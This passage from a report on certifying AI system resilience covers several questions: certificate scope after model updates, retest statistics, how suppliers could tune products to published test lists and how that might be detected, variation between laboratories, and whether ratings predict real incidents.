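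Resilience is one of 25 properties that the 2024 outline offers to scheme owners. The outline has a table for describing each property and listing its controls, assessment methods and standards, but the cells are empty. According to a note, a property will probably have to be removed if nobody can describe it in a measurable way. TS 25864, the planned specification on resilience assessment, could fill the row for resilience.

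The drafters disagreed about whether to certify the AI system or the organisation behind it. Certifiers assess organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, is developing accreditation for those certifiers. Some commenters on the outline thought certifying both the system and the organisation gave the strongest assurance. Others objected that an organisation sets its own objectives under a management standard, and these may fall short of what the public expects. The objection seems right for resilience, because a well-managed company can sell an assistant that books the wrong date for nine days and keep its certificate.

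### What a certificate means after an update

The note on updates in the 2024 outline begins "Not sure how to tackle this". It leaves open how much a supplier can change a certified system before the system needs a new assessment, and whether each scheme owner should decide.

A resilience certificate is evidence about the version the laboratory tested. If the supplier replaces the language model, the certificate is weak evidence of how the new model will respond to a calendar outage, although it remains good evidence about unchanged parts, such as the backup connection. The certificate should therefore identify the version of the model and the software around it. ISO/IEC's outline suggests including a unique identification of the system, its intended uses and an expiry date, but an expiry date alone gives little protection if the model changes every month.

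Repeating the whole assessment every month would be expensive, so a scheme could require a short retest after each update and a full one only if the short one goes badly. Suppose the certified version fails 1% of runs in the date test and an update raises this to 10%. In 30 new runs, the updated version would have a 96% chance of failing at least once, but an unchanged system would also have a 26% chance. Requiring two failures before a full retest would cut these false alarms to about 4%, but it would also lower the chance of detecting the worse version to 82%.

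Certification bodies also need rules for the months between assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, already has sections on surveillance, special audits and suspending certificates. A scheme for certifying AI products could treat an unannounced change of model as grounds for a special audit.

### Tuning and differences between laboratories

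Suppliers can prepare for a known list of disturbances, and a score gives them more ways to do well without becoming more resilient. They can raise an average by working on whichever response is easiest to improve, or stop improving once they reach a floor. They can also retake the test until they pass. If a system truly retains 75% and each test has a typical error of three points, it has a 5% chance of reaching a pass mark of 80% in one attempt but a 39% chance of reaching it at least once in ten. Scheme owners can prevent this by registering every attempt before it starts and publishing all the results.

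To detect tuning, a laboratory can test certified systems on new disturbances of the same kind and severity as the published ones. If the certified systems retain 90% of their performance on the published list and 60% on the new one, while systems that were never certified do equally badly on both, the suppliers have probably tuned their products to the published list.

Two laboratories may also get different results because they tested different things. One might test the assistant's model alone, while the other includes the program that checks for failed calls and the receptionist who corrects the bookings. ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, a proposed standard, is meant to solve this problem. It notes that descriptions of AI systems vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes results from different assessment bodies hard to compare.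 It adds that ISO/IEC 42007 doesn't define how to describe a system.

Even with the same description, laboratories will differ in equipment and staff. Suppose each laboratory's results are typically six points too high or too low. If two systems truly differ by five points and each goes to a different laboratory, the worse one will score higher about 28% of the time. Repeating the test in the same laboratory won't help, because every run there has the same error. The scheme owner can measure these differences by sending one unchanged system to all the laboratories. If its results vary more between laboratories than scores vary between products, buyers shouldn't compare ratings from different laboratories.

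### Whether a rating predicts real incidents

Perfect agreement between laboratories would show only that they measure the same thing. For a rating to be useful, highly rated systems must also lose less and recover faster in real incidents than other systems do, and none of the schemes above has published evidence of this.

The most direct study would rate many systems, record what happened to them over the next year and compare the ratings with the outcomes. If 5% of highly rated systems and 10% of poorly rated ones had a serious incident in that year, researchers would need about 435 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing recovery times would take fewer observations. If highly rated systems recovered twice as fast, and individual times typically varied by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, roughly 33 incidents in each group would be enough.

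A failure at a large supplier would allow an even better comparison, because it disturbs many systems in the same way at the same time. If a popular language model went offline for three hours, researchers could check whether the earlier ratings of the systems that use it predicted how much service each one kept and how soon it returned to normal. The result would apply to outages and might not extend to wrong data or attacks.

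Such studies need better records than most companies keep. In April 2026 the Government of India (2026) officially listed TEC 57090:2025, a standard format for a database of AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* reports that the proposed guidelines would require details of the application, cause, location, sector and severity of harm. To check a resilience rating, researchers would also need to know the system's version, how long it took to recover and how heavily people were using it.

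The records could still mislead. An organisation with good monitoring notices more of its failures, so it might report more incidents than a careless one and seem less resilient. Well-run organisations may also buy highly rated systems and repair them faster because they have better staff, so the rating would predict fast recovery even though the system didn't cause it. Comparing systems with different ratings inside the same organisation would help to separate the system's effect from the organisation's.

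### Standardising now or waiting

The case for acting early is partly commercial. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that independent checks give companies the confidence to invest in AI. It counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, of which independent firms made up a fairly small part. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds that certifying assurance processes would quickly make them more consistent.

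Researchers also need many organisations to record the same measures before they can find out which ones predict real incidents. If five schemes start timing at five different moments, researchers will have trouble combining the results, and the evidence people are waiting for may never accumulate.

The main argument for waiting is that a standard can fix the wrong thing in place. ICAEW's article warns that certification can be too expensive for small firms and that standards may be too static for such a fast-changing field. The UK government decided against certifying assurance organisations for the time being because the market was too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations", according to the roadmap as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). In October 2024, the national standards bodies of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to balloting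 the specification for reliability assessment, and those of three other countries abstained. The committee's resolutions don't record their reasons, so the objections may have been only to that particular proposal.

Each side has a point about a different part of a standard. A common way to describe the system, the disturbance and the performance curve would be useful now and fairly easy to correct later. A pass mark is harder to withdraw once suppliers have paid for certificates and buyers have written it into contracts, so a general one should wait for evidence that it predicts something. Dangerous uses need pass marks sooner and don't have to wait for that evidence. For example, a hospital can set the minimum performance for its blood-pressure pump today because doctors already know roughly how long a patient can go without the drug.
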